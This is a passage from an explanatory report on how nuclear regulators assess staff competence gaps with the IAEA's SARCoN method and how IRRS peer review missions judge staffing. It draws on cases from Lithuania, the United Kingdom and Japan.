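The individual gaps add up to 11 levels, but the unit lacks only one, because it needs one person who can judge a seismic hazard analysis, not three. But a manager who saw only the unit's gap might conclude that Ana could review the case alone, although she still knows little about how a regulator examines one.

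Averages would also be misleading because the average level in review and assessment is 2, which would give the unit a gap of 1 even though Ben is fully competent in that area.

Chloe's gap of 3 in seismic hazards is the largest in the table and probably the least important. Turning her into a seismologist would take years and waste her other abilities, so it makes more sense to give the seismic analysis to Ana. Ben can lead the review, and Chloe can check the case against the regulations and write to the operator. This arrangement costs nothing and makes most of the 11 levels irrelevant to the review.

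It does not deal with the unit's remaining gap, because Ana has medium competence in seismic hazards and the case requires high. The best remedy depends on the circumstances:

- **Training** suits a regulator that has time. The step from medium to high is short on the scale but can take years in practice.
- **Reassignment** is the quickest answer if the regulator already has a more experienced seismologist, for example in a unit that reviews sites for waste repositories. In that case the unit has a gap and the regulator as a whole has none.
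- **Recruitment** makes sense if many seismic cases are on the way. The IAEA recommends it particularly for long-term gaps.
- **Outside support** fits a single difficult case. Ana knows enough to specify the work and question the consultant's results, so the regulator would still be an intelligent customer. If she left, it might not be.
- **Knowledge networks** could put Ana in touch with a regulator that has reviewed a similar site. Her counterpart there could tell her which assumptions to look at closely, but would be unlikely to do the review for her.

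The unit also depends heavily on Ben. If he retired, the highest level in review and assessment would fall to 2, creating a second gap. A cautious manager could apply the same rule to the second most competent person in each area, which better measures how well the unit would cope with a resignation. The levels would then be 2 in regulations, 1 in seismic hazards, 2 in review and assessment and 2 in communication, for a total gap of 3 instead of 1.

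### Turning a gap into training

Ana most clearly needs training in review and assessment, where she has a gap of two levels. For this, the IAEA recommends the systematic approach to training (SAT), a five-phase procedure that many organizations outside nuclear regulation also use.

In the analysis phase, the training coordinator and Ben would work out what Ana must be able to do, such as spotting that an operator has left a known fault out of its calculations. In the design phase, they would turn this into learning objectives and decide how to tell whether she has met them. They would then develop the materials, perhaps by choosing an old safety case whose weaknesses Ben knows.

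Most of the training would take place on the job. The IAEA describes trainees first observing a task, then assisting with it, and finally carrying it out themselves. It warns supervisors not to treat the trainee as just "an extra pair of hands", which Ben might be tempted to do when he has a deadline. In the last phase, evaluation, the regulator would ask Ana, her trainers and her manager for their views. The IAEA also suggests asking the operators, who may notice whether an assessor's questions have improved.

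Many regulators prefer experienced colleagues to outside trainers for teaching staff, because a course for plant staff covers the same technology from the operator's point of view. Teaching leaves these colleagues, whom the regulator can least spare, with less time for reviews.

### Who has used the method

The best-documented use of the quadrant model is in Latin America and Spain. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Devising a Programme for Competence Acquisition and Development* (2016) describe a project called CReAN, run by an association of regulators from ten Ibero-American countries. The project adopted the model while the IAEA was still drafting the handbook, translated and adapted the list of competences, and reported its experience to the IAEA.

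Its main product was a set of 28 posts for licensing and overseeing a nuclear power reactor, on the assumption that the regulator does its technical work itself. They range from a licensing coordinator to specialists in severe accidents, human factors and radioactive waste. The number of posts needed changes over the reactor's life:

| Stage | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| Siting | 6 |
| Construction | 20 |
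| Commissioning | 26 |
| Operation | 23 |
| Decommissioning | 9 |

The figures count types of post rather than people. A regulator with a large fleet may need ten people in one type of post, while a small regulator may ask one person to cover two. The specialist in natural and human-induced events, who would handle the seismic case in the example, is among the six needed from the beginning.

The project set separate levels for knowledge, skills and attitudes, which is more precise than a single score. An inspector of mechanical systems needs high competence in most assessment work in that field but only medium competence in one part of it, because the licensing coordinator has an overview of the whole assessment. The levels for attitudes were harder to fill in. The guidelines give 22 example lines from the profiles of these two posts, all from the quadrant on regulatory practices, and only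 one has a required level for attitude.

The project worked through the method in detail for three posts and concluded that the model was fit for practical use. This is good evidence that experienced regulators can write such profiles and agree on them, but it does not show that people who match a profile review safety cases better than people who do not.

CReAN also examined how seven of the countries trained their regulatory staff. Four of the countries in the association had regulated power reactors for more than 40 years, yet the IAEA reports that training programmes were largely informal and optional. On-the-job training was informal in all the countries examined. Only one had made training a full part of its management system and measured whether it worked. The project based these findings on national reports and a list of strengths and weaknesses, a looser method than rating staff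 against profiles.

How a country elsewhere uses the profiles seems to depend on how advanced its nuclear programme is. According to Gil Martin, countries new to nuclear power use them mainly to plan and recruit their workforce. This makes sense because a regulator with hardly any staff has little to gain from a gap analysis. Countries that already have nuclear plants use the gaps to choose between training, reorganization, recruitment and outsourcing.

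Gil Martin describes the method as a success at many regulators around the world but gives no figures for the gaps they found or closed, or for what the exercise cost. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much better the method is than relying on a manager who knows the staff well.

The IAEA still promotes this kind of analysis. Its *Regional Workshop on Organization and Staffing of an Effectively Independent Regulatory Body* (2025), in Dakar, was meant to help radiation safety regulators identify the competences they need, plan their workforce and assess their staff. The method is also spreading beyond safety. The programme of the IAEA's 2026 conference on regulatory systems included a talk by Oleg Bukharin of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States on using SARCoN to develop regulators' competence in nuclear security. The programme also included talks by regulators from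 Ghana, Malaysia, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe on how they build competence.

### How far to trust the results

The self-ratings are probably the weakest part of SARCoN. In the example, Ana rated herself 2 in seismic hazards. If she had chosen 3, the unit's only gap would have disappeared, and the regulator would have had no reason to look for help with a difficult case. She might have done this in good faith, because an academic seismologist may not know what a high level of competence means in reactor safety.

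Staff may also have reasons to distort their self-ratings. They may rate themselves too high if they hope for promotion, especially if the regulator takes its information from performance reviews, or too low if they want to attend a course abroad.

The IAEA's main safeguard is the manager's review. This should work fairly well for skills that managers see every day, such as communication or teamwork, but it works badly for rare specialisms. If Ana knows more about earthquakes than anyone else at the regulator, her manager has no basis for correcting her score. The review is therefore weakest where the regulator depends on a single expert and a mistake would do the most damage.

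None of SARCoN's three processes requires an examination or an outside assessor, but a regulator can add them. For example, it could ask Ana to review an old safety case that contains known errors, and compare her findings with those of a foreign specialist. The IAEA recommends a career system in which regulators formally certify competence, and cites Brazil's procedure for certifying and ranking inspectors as a good practice. It also offers expert reviews of how a country educates and trains people in nuclear safety or radiation protection. Those reviews could show that a regulator has no training plan for its assessors, but they would not test an individual assessor's knowledge.

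In *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs for Regulatory Bodies of Nuclear Facilities*, an undated description of SARCoN, the IAEA states that its steering committee validated the method. The approval of experienced regulators is some evidence for the method, particularly for the completeness of its list of competences, but it does not establish that the ratings are accurate. Testing that would require comparing people's self-ratings with how well they perform.

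People may misjudge their own behavioural competences, as when poor listeners don't know that they listen poorly. The IAEA (2020) announced a training course on a new method for assessing these competences in nuclear organizations, so it apparently saw a need for something more specialized than a general questionnaire.

The required levels are also open to question, because the managers who set them may have to explain any gaps to their superiors. If the head of Ana's unit decided that the seismic case was routine and needed only medium competence, the gap would close without anyone learning anything. That decision might be correct for a reactor in a region with few earthquakes, but an outsider would need to know about the site as well as the scores to judge it.

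This difficulty arises partly because the scale is coarse. The difference between medium and high competence depends on what counts as a routine case, and two managers could easily disagree about that. High competence also covers both sophisticated technical cases and strategic work, so a skilled analyst and a capable director could get the same score for very different abilities. The IAEA allows regulators to use more levels and write their own definitions, but this makes scores harder to compare between countries.

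More detail also means more work. The handbook contains about 90 sample KSAs. Only five are technical, because the IAEA words them to fit any scientific field, and a regulator has to repeat them for each field it needs. Covering all 39 fields in the handbook would bring the total to about 150. A regulator with 200 tasks would then have 30,000 required levels to consider, although most would be "not applicable". If its 30 technical staff rated themselves on every KSA, managers would have 4,500 ratings to review every three years. Each new regulation or reactor design could change some of the required levels in the meantime.

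The IAEA does not expect every regulator to do all this. In 2001 it acknowledged that the systematic approach to training takes considerable time, and that small regulators might have to introduce the practices it described gradually. Gil Martin presents SARCoN as modular. A regulator can stop after building the profiles, which he considers progress for many countries, or work with the 18 areas instead of individual KSAs. It can also go into detail only where the risks justify it.

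Rating staff only by broad area would reduce the 30,000 levels to 3,600, but it could hide an important gap. Suppose Ben is a leading expert on how metals age but knows little about earthquakes. He would deserve a 3 in a single rating for specialized science and technology, and the unit would appear to have no technical gap. A small regulator would therefore do better to use broad areas for most of its work and separate ratings for the few specialisms its biggest decisions depend on.

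Even an accurate gap analysis does not show whether a regulator has enough people. Suppose Ana reaches the required level and the unit's gap falls to zero. The regulator in the earlier staffing example expects six major safety reviews a year, and each employee has 1,300 hours for such work. If each review needs 500 hours from someone with Ben's competence, the total is 3,000 hours, more than twice what Ben can supply. SARCoN would still show no gap, because it records people's competence levels, not their available hours. A regulator needs both calculations, and a government cannot show that its regulator has enough staff by citing only the absence of competence gaps.

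The IAEA describes competent staff as necessary but not sufficient for a competent regulator. For example, Ben may find a serious flaw in the seismic case and report it clearly, but his superiors may still approve the case because the operator is in a hurry.

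## How a peer review mission examines a regulator

In an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, regulators from other countries assess the regulator, whereas in SARCoN its managers and staff assess themselves. Staffing is one of many subjects the reviewers examine. They spend about two weeks in the country, but four to seven years can pass between the government's request and the follow-up visit.

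### One service in place of several

The IAEA used to offer separate reviews of nuclear regulators, radiation safety and the physical protection of nuclear material. The IAEA (2002) wrote guidelines for the International Regulatory Review Teams, which advised the regulators. The IAEA recognized that these services had much in common, especially on a country's laws and the work of its regulator, so a government that invited two teams could have to explain the same laws to both.

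The agency introduced IRRS in 2006 as an integrated replacement. Romania, the United Kingdom and France hosted the first missions, according to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, an early description of the scheme. The IAEA counted 149 missions from 2006 to 2024, and missions in 2026 to Japan, Belgium and Lithuania helped take the total past 150. In an unusual 2024 mission, a team reviewed the IAEA's own internal system for regulating radiation safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

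Teams follow the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), which replaced the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines* (2013). The IAEA divides the review into twelve modules:

| Module | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | What the government must do |
| 2 | International obligations and cooperation |
| 3 | The regulator's responsibilities and functions, including its staffing |
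| 4 | The regulator's management system |
| 5–9 | Authorization, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, regulations and guides |
| 10 | Emergency preparedness and response |
| 11 | The interface with nuclear security (optional) |
| 12 | Safety infrastructure for a first nuclear power programme (optional) |

A full-scope mission covers the first ten. It also includes policy discussions, in which the reviewers and their hosts exchange experience on a difficult question that the host has usually chosen.

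Two other IAEA services are easy to confuse with IRRS. An Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) is for countries introducing or expanding nuclear power, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, and it covers everything such a programme needs, of which the regulator is only one part. An Education and Training Appraisal (EduTA), for which the IAEA issued guidelines in May 2025, is much narrower, covering how a country educates and trains people in radiation protection.

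### Preparing for the visit

A mission begins when a government formally requests one, though the IAEA may first suggest it to a country that it thinks would benefit. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Republic of Lithuania* (2026) follows one recent case from start to finish. Lithuania has shut down its only nuclear power plant, at Ignalina, and is dismantling it. Its two regulators are VATESI, for nuclear facilities, and the Radiation Protection Centre (RSC), for hospitals, industry and other users of radiation.

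| Step | Usual timing | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Government's request | 2–3 years before the mission | February 2024 |
| Preparatory meeting | 6–9 months before | 21–22 October 2025 |
| Documents sent to the team | 2 months before | March 2026 |
| First team meeting | The day before | 17 May 2026 |
| Mission | 9–15 days | 18–29 May 2026 |
| Final report | Within 2 months of the host's comments | Published on 20 July 2026 |
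| Follow-up mission | 2–4 years after | Not yet due |

The host needs most of the time before the mission for its self-assessment. The IAEA provides a method and online software for this, called SARIS (Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety). Its name resembles SARCoN, but it covers a country's laws, institutions and procedures and does not rate individual employees. A regulator that has used SARCoN could attach the results as evidence.

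SARIS has five phases. The host first organizes the work, which may involve several ministries and agencies. Its staff then answer a set of questions for each module and attach supporting documents. In the third phase they compare the answers with the Safety Requirements and look for weaknesses, and in the fourth they turn their conclusions into an action plan. They should finish these four phases well before the reviewers arrive. The fifth phase is to carry out the plan and monitor progress.

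The self-assessment usually takes more than nine months. In response to feedback from regulators, the IAEA has shortened the questionnaires and matched them more closely to the IRRS guidelines, according to its *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*. Countries that choose the module on a first nuclear power programme use a similar method, IRIS, to compare their progress with the actions in SSG-16.

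A regulator has some reason to be frank in its answers, though its government may be less pleased if it reports a staff shortage. If the regulator says it has too few inspectors and the reviewers agree, it can take their finding to the finance ministry.

At the preparatory meeting, the team leader, an IAEA coordinator and the host agree on the terms of reference, including the scope. A government that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility must justify it, and the IAEA then calls the mission limited-scope. The scope matters for staffing because a country could have a well-staffed nuclear regulator and a badly understaffed radiation regulator. Lithuania included everything its two regulators oversee.

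The host then sends the team its advance reference material, which consists of the self-assessment, a summary for each module and supporting documents such as laws and internal procedures. The material must be in English, the working language of every mission, so a regulator that works in another language may have a lot to translate. The reviewers read the parts relevant to their modules and give the coordinator their first impressions before they travel.

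### Choosing the reviewers

A typical team has 12 to 21 experts. Lithuania's had 12, each from a different country, plus two IAEA staff members and an observer. Larger nuclear programmes need larger teams. World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA* describes a 24-member team that spent 12 days in China.

The IAEA's coordinator selects the reviewers. Most are senior staff of national regulators, but a few may come from technical support organizations. According to the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency either invites specific people or asks its member states for someone with a particular specialism. The team leader must be a senior regulator with extensive experience as an IRRS reviewer. At least half of the other reviewers should have taken part in a mission before, either as reviewers or as staff of a host regulator who worked with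 a visiting team. The IAEA fills the remaining places with newcomers, whom it prefers to train first.

The training covers how to conduct a review, write the report and behave towards the hosts. The IAEA trained 120 experts in its first three courses and added them to a database from which it recruits. There is also an online refresher course of nine modules, each ending with a test, and the whole team gets a briefing the day before the mission. None of this tests whether a reviewer is a good judge of a technical subject such as accident analysis. For that, the IAEA relies on the reviewer's career and on the government or colleagues who put them forward.

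To avoid conflicts of interest, the coordinator consults the host country about the choice of reviewers. The host may know, for example, that a proposed reviewer once advised its power company. But a host could also use the consultation to object to a reviewer known to be strict. The IAEA makes the final selection, which limits this risk but probably does not remove it.

Regulators can spare their senior staff only for short periods, and the IAEA describes finding enough leaders and experts every year as "a continuous challenge". Reviewers also learn from seeing how their counterparts in another country work, and the IAEA lists this mutual learning among the purposes of a mission.

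### Two weeks on site

The mission opens with a meeting between the team, the regulator's managers and government officials. In Lithuania, those attending included advisers from the president's office, the government and the health ministry. It helps to have such people there because some findings may require government action.

The reviewers then read documents, interview managers and staff, and watch the regulator at work. In Lithuania they accompanied inspectors to the Ignalina plant, a private clinic's radiology department and a company that calibrates instruments. They were there to observe the inspectors, so a fault in the clinic's X-ray machine would interest them mainly if the inspector overlooked it.

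Reviewers can use each source to correct the others. The documents may show that a regulator has an excellent procedure for training inspectors, but a young inspector might admit in an interview to having had no training since joining. During a visit, the reviewer might notice that the inspector asks only the questions on a checklist and accepts every answer. Observing inspectors at work is the closest a mission comes to seeing competence directly, but it covers only a few people on a day when they know they are being watched.

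Reviewers may also talk to the companies that the regulator oversees. At Ignalina, a plant representative told them that communication with VATESI was good, partly because VATESI's staff knew the plant well. This is evidence of competence, although an operator has little to gain from criticizing its regulator in front of foreign reviewers.

### How the team judges staffing

Under Module 3, the reviewers check the regulator against Requirement 18 of GSR Part 1. They ask about its human resources plan, how it will replace people who leave, and the analysis behind its training programme. Several other parts of a mission bear on the same subject:

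| Part of the review | What the reviewers look at | Evidence in the Lithuanian case |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1, competence for safety | Whether the country can educate and train enough specialists | Laws on qualified staff; the education ministry's duty to organize nuclear training |
| Module 3, organization and resources | Whether the regulator's structure and resources suit its tasks | Organizational structure, budget, and approved and filled posts |
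| Module 3, staffing and competence | How the regulator plans its workforce and trains people | Procedures on personnel and training, job descriptions, annual training plans |
| Module 3, advisory bodies and support organizations | Whether outside advisers are independent | Purchasing rules and declarations of impartiality |
| Module 4, management system | Whether the regulator's processes, which include training, are documented, resourced and regularly reviewed | Strategic and annual plans, internal audits and management reviews |

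The modules on authorization, inspection and the other regulatory functions can also reveal a staff shortage. A reviewer who finds many overdue inspections under Module 7 might ask a colleague working on Module 3 whether the regulator has enough inspectors.

In Lithuania, VATESI had filled 55 of its 64 approved posts, and RSC had 60 employees. The team judged that both regulators allocated resources appropriate to their mandates and planned for and ensured the competence of their staff. The IAEA report supports the second judgement by describing procedures. VATESI's heads of division continually evaluate their employees' workload, and RSC considers individual performance evaluations in its annual training plans. The relevant sections do not calculate how many people either regulator needs or comment on VATESI's nine empty posts.

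The standards give no staffing ratio, so reviewers have nothing to compare 55 or 64 with, and they concentrate on how the regulator arrives at its number. A regulator with good procedures but a bad estimate of its workload might therefore pass, unless the estimate has caused visible problems, such as delayed reviews.

The reviewers also have little time for each topic. In Lithuania, twelve people working for ten weekdays provided 120 person-days, or about 11 for each of the eleven modules if divided equally. Module 3 has eight topics, so an equal split would have left roughly one and a half person-days for the staffing and competence of two regulators with 115 employees between them. The real division was surely different, and the reviewers had read the documents beforehand, but the estimate suggests that nobody could have checked the competence of individual employees.

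A reviewer can do a good deal in a day and a half, though. The invented regulator from the earlier sections has 30 technical staff and depends on Ben to lead its reviews of safety cases. The reviewer would have read its human resources plan at home. On the first morning she could ask how the managers arrived at 30, and whether records of past reviews support their assumption of 2,000 hours per review. She could then ask Ben who takes over when he is ill. If nobody does, the regulator's dependence on him is probably its main staffing problem.

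### From observation to finding

Each finding in an IRRS report is accompanied by an observation, which describes what the team found, and a basis, which quotes the relevant passage of an IAEA document. A reviewer may not simply write that a regulator should hire more people. This format keeps reviewers from recommending that a host copy the practices of their home countries, and it lets the host check whether the quoted text supports the criticism.

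For Ben's regulator, the result could look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Only one member of staff can lead the review of a major safety case, and the human resources plan does not provide for a successor. |
| Basis | GSR Part 1, paragraph 4.12, which requires a strategy for making up for the departure of qualified staff. |
| Recommendation | The regulatory body should add to its human resources plan a strategy for replacing staff with essential expertise. |

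Reviewers make three kinds of finding, including recommendations and suggestions. They make a **recommendation** where something the Safety Requirements call for is missing, incomplete or inadequately put into practice. They make a **suggestion** where the regulator could work better or more efficiently, for example by using its existing staff differently, even if it already meets the requirements. A recommendation has to cite a Safety Requirement (or a code of conduct, if the host has agreed to that), but a suggestion may cite a Safety Guide or another IAEA document.

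In a recommendation, the team writes that the regulator "should" do something, and in a suggestion, that it "should consider" doing it. A plain "should" therefore marks the more serious finding, although in the safety standards the word marks the less binding documents.

A **good practice** is an arrangement that goes beyond the requirements and is so much better than those generally seen elsewhere that other regulators could take it as a model. The IAEA's *Staffing and competence of the regulatory body*, a collection of good practices, includes one from an earlier mission to Lithuania, in 2016. RSC planned training for all its employees, held quarterly seminars where they shared what they had learned on international courses, and asked them a year later whether the training had been useful. Reviewers can record a "good performance" for something commendable that falls short of this standard.

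Choosing between a recommendation and a suggestion takes judgement, and two teams might decide the same case differently. In 2026 the reviewers observed that RSC had no arrangements to prevent conflicts of interest on the committee that advises it. Their basis was paragraph 4.20 of GSR Part 1, under which regulators "shall" make such arrangements. The team only suggested that RSC consider making them, although the requirement would seem to justify a recommendation. The rules permit this, since a suggestion may also cite a Safety Requirement. Perhaps the reviewers thought the gap was minor because RSC consults the committee only when it needs to.

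Reviewers must also name the body responsible for acting on a finding. For a staff shortage, they have to decide whether the regulator or the government should fix it.

The IAEA warns readers at the front of the Lithuanian report not to compare the number of findings between countries. Such comparisons can mislead because missions differ in scope, and one team may make one recommendation where another would make three. A count also gives the same weight to an undocumented review of an internal procedure as to a shortage of inspectors.

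### Who controls the report

The team drafts its report during the mission. The host checks the draft for factual errors, and at the exit meeting the team leader presents the main results and hands over a revised version. The host can send further corrections in the following weeks, but the findings usually stay the same. A regulator that disagrees with a criticism therefore has to argue against it before the team leaves.

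The IAEA sends the final report to the government through official channels and encourages it to publish, but the host country decides whether to do so. After the UK's mission in October 2019, publication was "subject to ministerial agreement" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK*, 2019). Japan's regulator received its report on 6 May 2026, three months after the mission ended, and had posted it by 13 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

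The first public account is usually a press release, which comes much earlier than the full report and is often complimentary. In November 2026, for instance, World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026) reported that a mission had found the country's framework "well-established" and had suggested further improvements. Readers have to wait for the findings in the full report to learn whether a regulator has enough staff.

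The IRRS mission to Lithuania made five recommendations and eight suggestions. According to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026), the two regulators will prepare a plan for acting on them and submit it to the government.

The host's staff spend time on the self-assessment and the mission, and other countries' regulators lend senior employees for two weeks. The EU and the IAEA shared the cost of missions within the European Union under a series of agreements that ran from 2011 to 2023. The EU's money also supported the first revision of the guidelines, simpler questionnaires and courses for reviewers, which have benefited countries outside the EU.

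### Closing a finding

The IAEA advises governments to request a follow-up mission two to four years after the first, and to plan both at the same time. Some follow-ups come later, such as the United Kingdom's in January 2024, more than four years after the original mission (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom*, 2024). Belgium's took place in March 2026, three years after its first mission (Dalton, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*, 2026).

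A follow-up team is usually smaller, because it mainly checks what the host has done about the earlier recommendations and suggestions. The team that returned to Spain had four regulators and four IAEA staff. It found that the country had adequately addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018. But according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework*, the team closed some outright and others because of "progress made and confidence" that Spain would finish the work in time.

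The second ground for closure is reasonable for staffing problems, which take years to solve. Suppose the follow-up team visits Ben's regulator and finds a succession plan, a funded post and a recruit who has just begun to learn from him. The team could close the recommendation, since the regulator has done everything it can for now, and it would be harsh to keep it open until the recruit became a senior assessor.

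The plan may still fail after the reviewers leave, for example if the recruit joins the power company or a new government freezes hiring. The finding would remain closed, and no IRRS team would review it again until the government requested another mission. A country that says it has closed all its recommendations may therefore have only begun some of the work. Readers can find out how much only from the explanation under each finding.

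### When a mission is a duty

An IRRS mission is voluntary for most countries, but EU members have a legal duty to invite an international peer review. Article 9(3) of the Nuclear Safety Directive (2009/71/Euratom) required each member state to assess its own regulatory framework and authority at least every ten years and to invite such a review. A 2014 amendment (2014/87/Euratom) moved the duty to Article 8e. The duty also applies to member states without nuclear power plants. A separate directive on radioactive waste calls for similar reviews, for which the IAEA offers another service, ARTEMIS.

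The Nuclear Safety Directive requires a peer review, but it does not have to be an IRRS mission. Member states have made IRRS their "preferred choice", according to NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, which includes interviews with two IAEA officials. Lithuania, for example, hosted missions in April 2016 and May 2026.

EU members also have less control over who sees the result. Lithuania's report goes to the European Commission and the other member states as well as to its own government, according to VATESI's *IAEA mission begins in Lithuania*. VATESI expected the results to influence international opinion of the country's nuclear safety. This gives a government a reason to deal with its weaknesses before the reviewers arrive, and perhaps also to present them favorably.

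Outside the EU, a government can put off a review indefinitely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to report to one another, but it does not require them to let foreign regulators interview their inspectors.

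## What missions have found about staffing

In October 2019, an IRRS team told three UK regulators to address staffing weaknesses. When a smaller team returned in January 2024, one regulator had filled all its posts, another had fewer radiation specialists than before, and the third still had at least a quarter of its posts vacant. All three had been recruiting in the same country over the same period, which makes it easier to see why one succeeded.

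### Radiation inspectors in the United Kingdom

The UK divides radiation safety among 15 regulatory bodies. Of the three staffing recommendations made in 2019, one went to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, including work with radiation outside nuclear sites. Another went to the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), which has a unit for radioactive substances. The third went to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects medical uses of radiation in England. None concerned the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees the nuclear power plants.

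The IAEA's report on the follow-up mission sets out what happened to each recommendation:

| Regulator | Problem in 2019 | Requirements cited (GSR Part 1) | Situation in January 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Could not inspect often enough | 16 and 18 | Five specialist inspectors, target of nine | Open |
| SEPA | 35% understaffed; no competence framework, training programme or human resources plan | 11 and 18 | Framework in use, no human resources plan, 25% of posts vacant | Closed |
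| CQC | Struggled to inspect every facility regularly | 16 and 18 | Staff up from six to ten | Closed |

HSE has specialist radiation inspectors for high-risk work, and other inspectors who check lower-risk uses of radiation alongside their general safety work. The 2019 team recommended more of both. HSE's senior management agreed to fund nine specialists, and HSE held six recruitment campaigns. In January 2024 it had five specialists, two of them new employees in training. The number of full-time equivalents had fallen since 2019.

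HSE had no plans to add to its nine inspectors for lower-risk work. Each did about ten radiation inspections a year, which made about 90 a year for Great Britain. HSE was carrying out about as many inspections of both kinds as it had before 2019, and the reviewers left the recommendation open.

Even the target of nine specialists might not be enough. Many organizations do high-risk work with radiation, and HSE found a high rate of breaches in the relatively few inspections it made up to 2019. Since October 2023, applicants for permission to do such work have had to submit a safety assessment, which HSE expects to improve their operations and reduce its own enforcement work. It also expects the nine specialists to clear a backlog of existing permissions in five years and to cover early work on fusion power, which HSE will regulate. If the safety assessments turn out to be poor, or fusion grows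 faster than expected, nine specialists will be too few.

The main obstacle to recruitment was pay. HSE told the reviewers that candidates found the job very attractive, but that it paid about 25% less than industry and other regulators, chiefly ONR. HSE began a pay review in 2021, and ministers in its parent department approved the resulting proposal in December 2023. When the mission opened on 23 January 2024, the proposal still needed approval from a Cabinet Office minister.

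HSE had also considered hiring consultants, but decided that this would not meet IAEA guidance for higher-hazard work. The IAEA's reviewers then suggested that it reconsider, quoting the guidance in GSG-12 that a regulator should seek outside help if it lacks expertise. Both positions had merit, because HSE needed help but had only three fully competent specialists who could judge a consultant's work.

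### A closed recommendation and an open shortage

SEPA's case shows that a closed recommendation can be a poor guide to staff numbers. The 2019 team had asked SEPA to continue developing a competence framework and to write a human resources and training plan. By 2024 SEPA had compiled a directory of training courses and had a framework that specified the knowledge and skills for each post, which staff used in annual performance reviews to identify gaps. It had not written the human resources plan, but the reviewers closed the recommendation because they were confident that SEPA would write it.

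The decision is defensible, since nobody had formally recommended that SEPA fill its vacancies. But the shortage had hardly changed since 2019, when the vacancy rate was 35%. The IAEA report puts the vacancies at 25% of posts in one passage and at 10 of 31 full-time equivalents (32%) in another. The two figures differ partly because some staff work reduced hours.

SEPA had coped by doing less. It gave priority to breaches of the rules, new permits and changes to existing ones, and asked companies to tell it early about upcoming issues. It hired outside experts for individual projects but not for its core duties, because it feared that its own staff would leave to become better-paid consultants. Its managers had described the reduced workload as temporary in 2019, but in 2024 they told the reviewers that it was untenable in the long run and would start to affect industry after a few more years.

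The reviewers responded to the vacancies with a new recommendation to the Scottish Government. SEPA estimated that it paid around 30% less than England's Environment Agency for a similar post, and that ONR and industry paid considerably more than that. SEPA has narrow salary bands and needs the government's agreement to pay supplements.

### Why the Care Quality Commission succeeded

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) got funding to raise its staff from six to ten and had filled every post by August 2023. The reviewers attributed its success to competitive salaries. CQC had also collected data on who used radiation for medical purposes and how safely, to decide which facilities to inspect more often.

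The comparison with HSE and SEPA suggests that pay made a large difference, but other explanations are possible. CQC's inspectors deal with medical uses of radiation, so it can probably recruit from hospitals, which employ many more radiation specialists than the companies that HSE and SEPA inspect. CQC also needed only four people, although HSE needed no more than four and failed to recruit them.

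The corresponding regulators in Scotland and Wales were in a worse position. Healthcare Improvement Scotland (HIS) had two inspectors who met all its competence requirements for this work, and one of them had moved to other duties at HIS. It planned to train four or five more. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales (HIW) could carry out eight inspections a year across Wales. It told the reviewers that it had not set inspection frequencies because it lacked the resources.

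These two shortages come under a 2019 recommendation that CQC, HIS and HIW develop inspection programmes, rather than under the staffing findings. The reviewers kept that recommendation open for HIS and HIW. HSE's shortage likewise affected a separate recommendation on how often it should inspect radiation sources. Counting only the staffing recommendations would therefore understate how much trouble staffing causes.

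### From the regulators to the government

The follow-up team closed 19 of the 24 recommendations from 2019. Its summary lists 10 of the 19 suggestions as closed, but the appendix lists only seven as still open, which would mean the team closed 12. The team also made four new recommendations and two new suggestions. Three of the new recommendations concern staff and resources, as does the suggestion that HSE consider outside experts.

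| New recommendation | Who must act | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that all regulators have adequate people and money | UK Government and devolved administrations | Some regulators lack the staff to carry out their oversight |
| Create the conditions for necessary recruitment, including competitive salaries | UK Government | HSE's rigid pay makes experienced staff leave and senior experts hard to recruit |
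| The same | Scottish Government | SEPA has the same problem |

All three rest on Requirement 3 of GSR Part 1, which obliges governments to give regulators the competence and resources they need. (The IAEA report labels the passage Requirement 1 in the two findings on pay.) In 2019, the reviewers told the regulators themselves to find more inspectors or write better plans. After four years of failed recruitment, the follow-up team seems to have concluded that HSE and SEPA could not solve the problem alone.

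The finding on resources also contradicted the UK Government's 2021 booklet on its safety policy, which said that the legal framework gave all regulators sufficient people and money. The reviewers learned that some regulators had cut back their oversight because of vacancies, and that the government had given them new duties without extra funding. The government acknowledged the difficulties at the start of the mission.

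In a policy discussion on recruitment and retention, the reviewers described what their own countries had tried. Some regulators supported master's students with their theses or offered internships, and some had arranged for students to earn university credits by working at the regulator. Others retrained specialists from other industries. One reviewer suggested bringing back retired staff to teach new ones.

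Experience with pay was mixed. Some regulators could set their own salaries, while others had to follow civil service scales with occasional exceptions for rare skills. In some countries, special pay for particular groups had not fully solved the staffing problem, though relocation payments had helped at least a little. Several regulators had tried promoting experts to a higher grade without making them managers, which worked in some places and created new difficulties in others. The UK was therefore unlikely to find a ready-made solution abroad, and the discussion included no figures showing which measures worked best.

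### Japan in 2016

Japan established its Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012, after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. When 19 experts from 17 countries reviewed it in January 2016, it had 920 full-time and 330 part-time staff, far more than HSE's radiation team. It had grown a great deal in 2014 by absorbing its technical support organization. More than 80% of its staff had a technical background.

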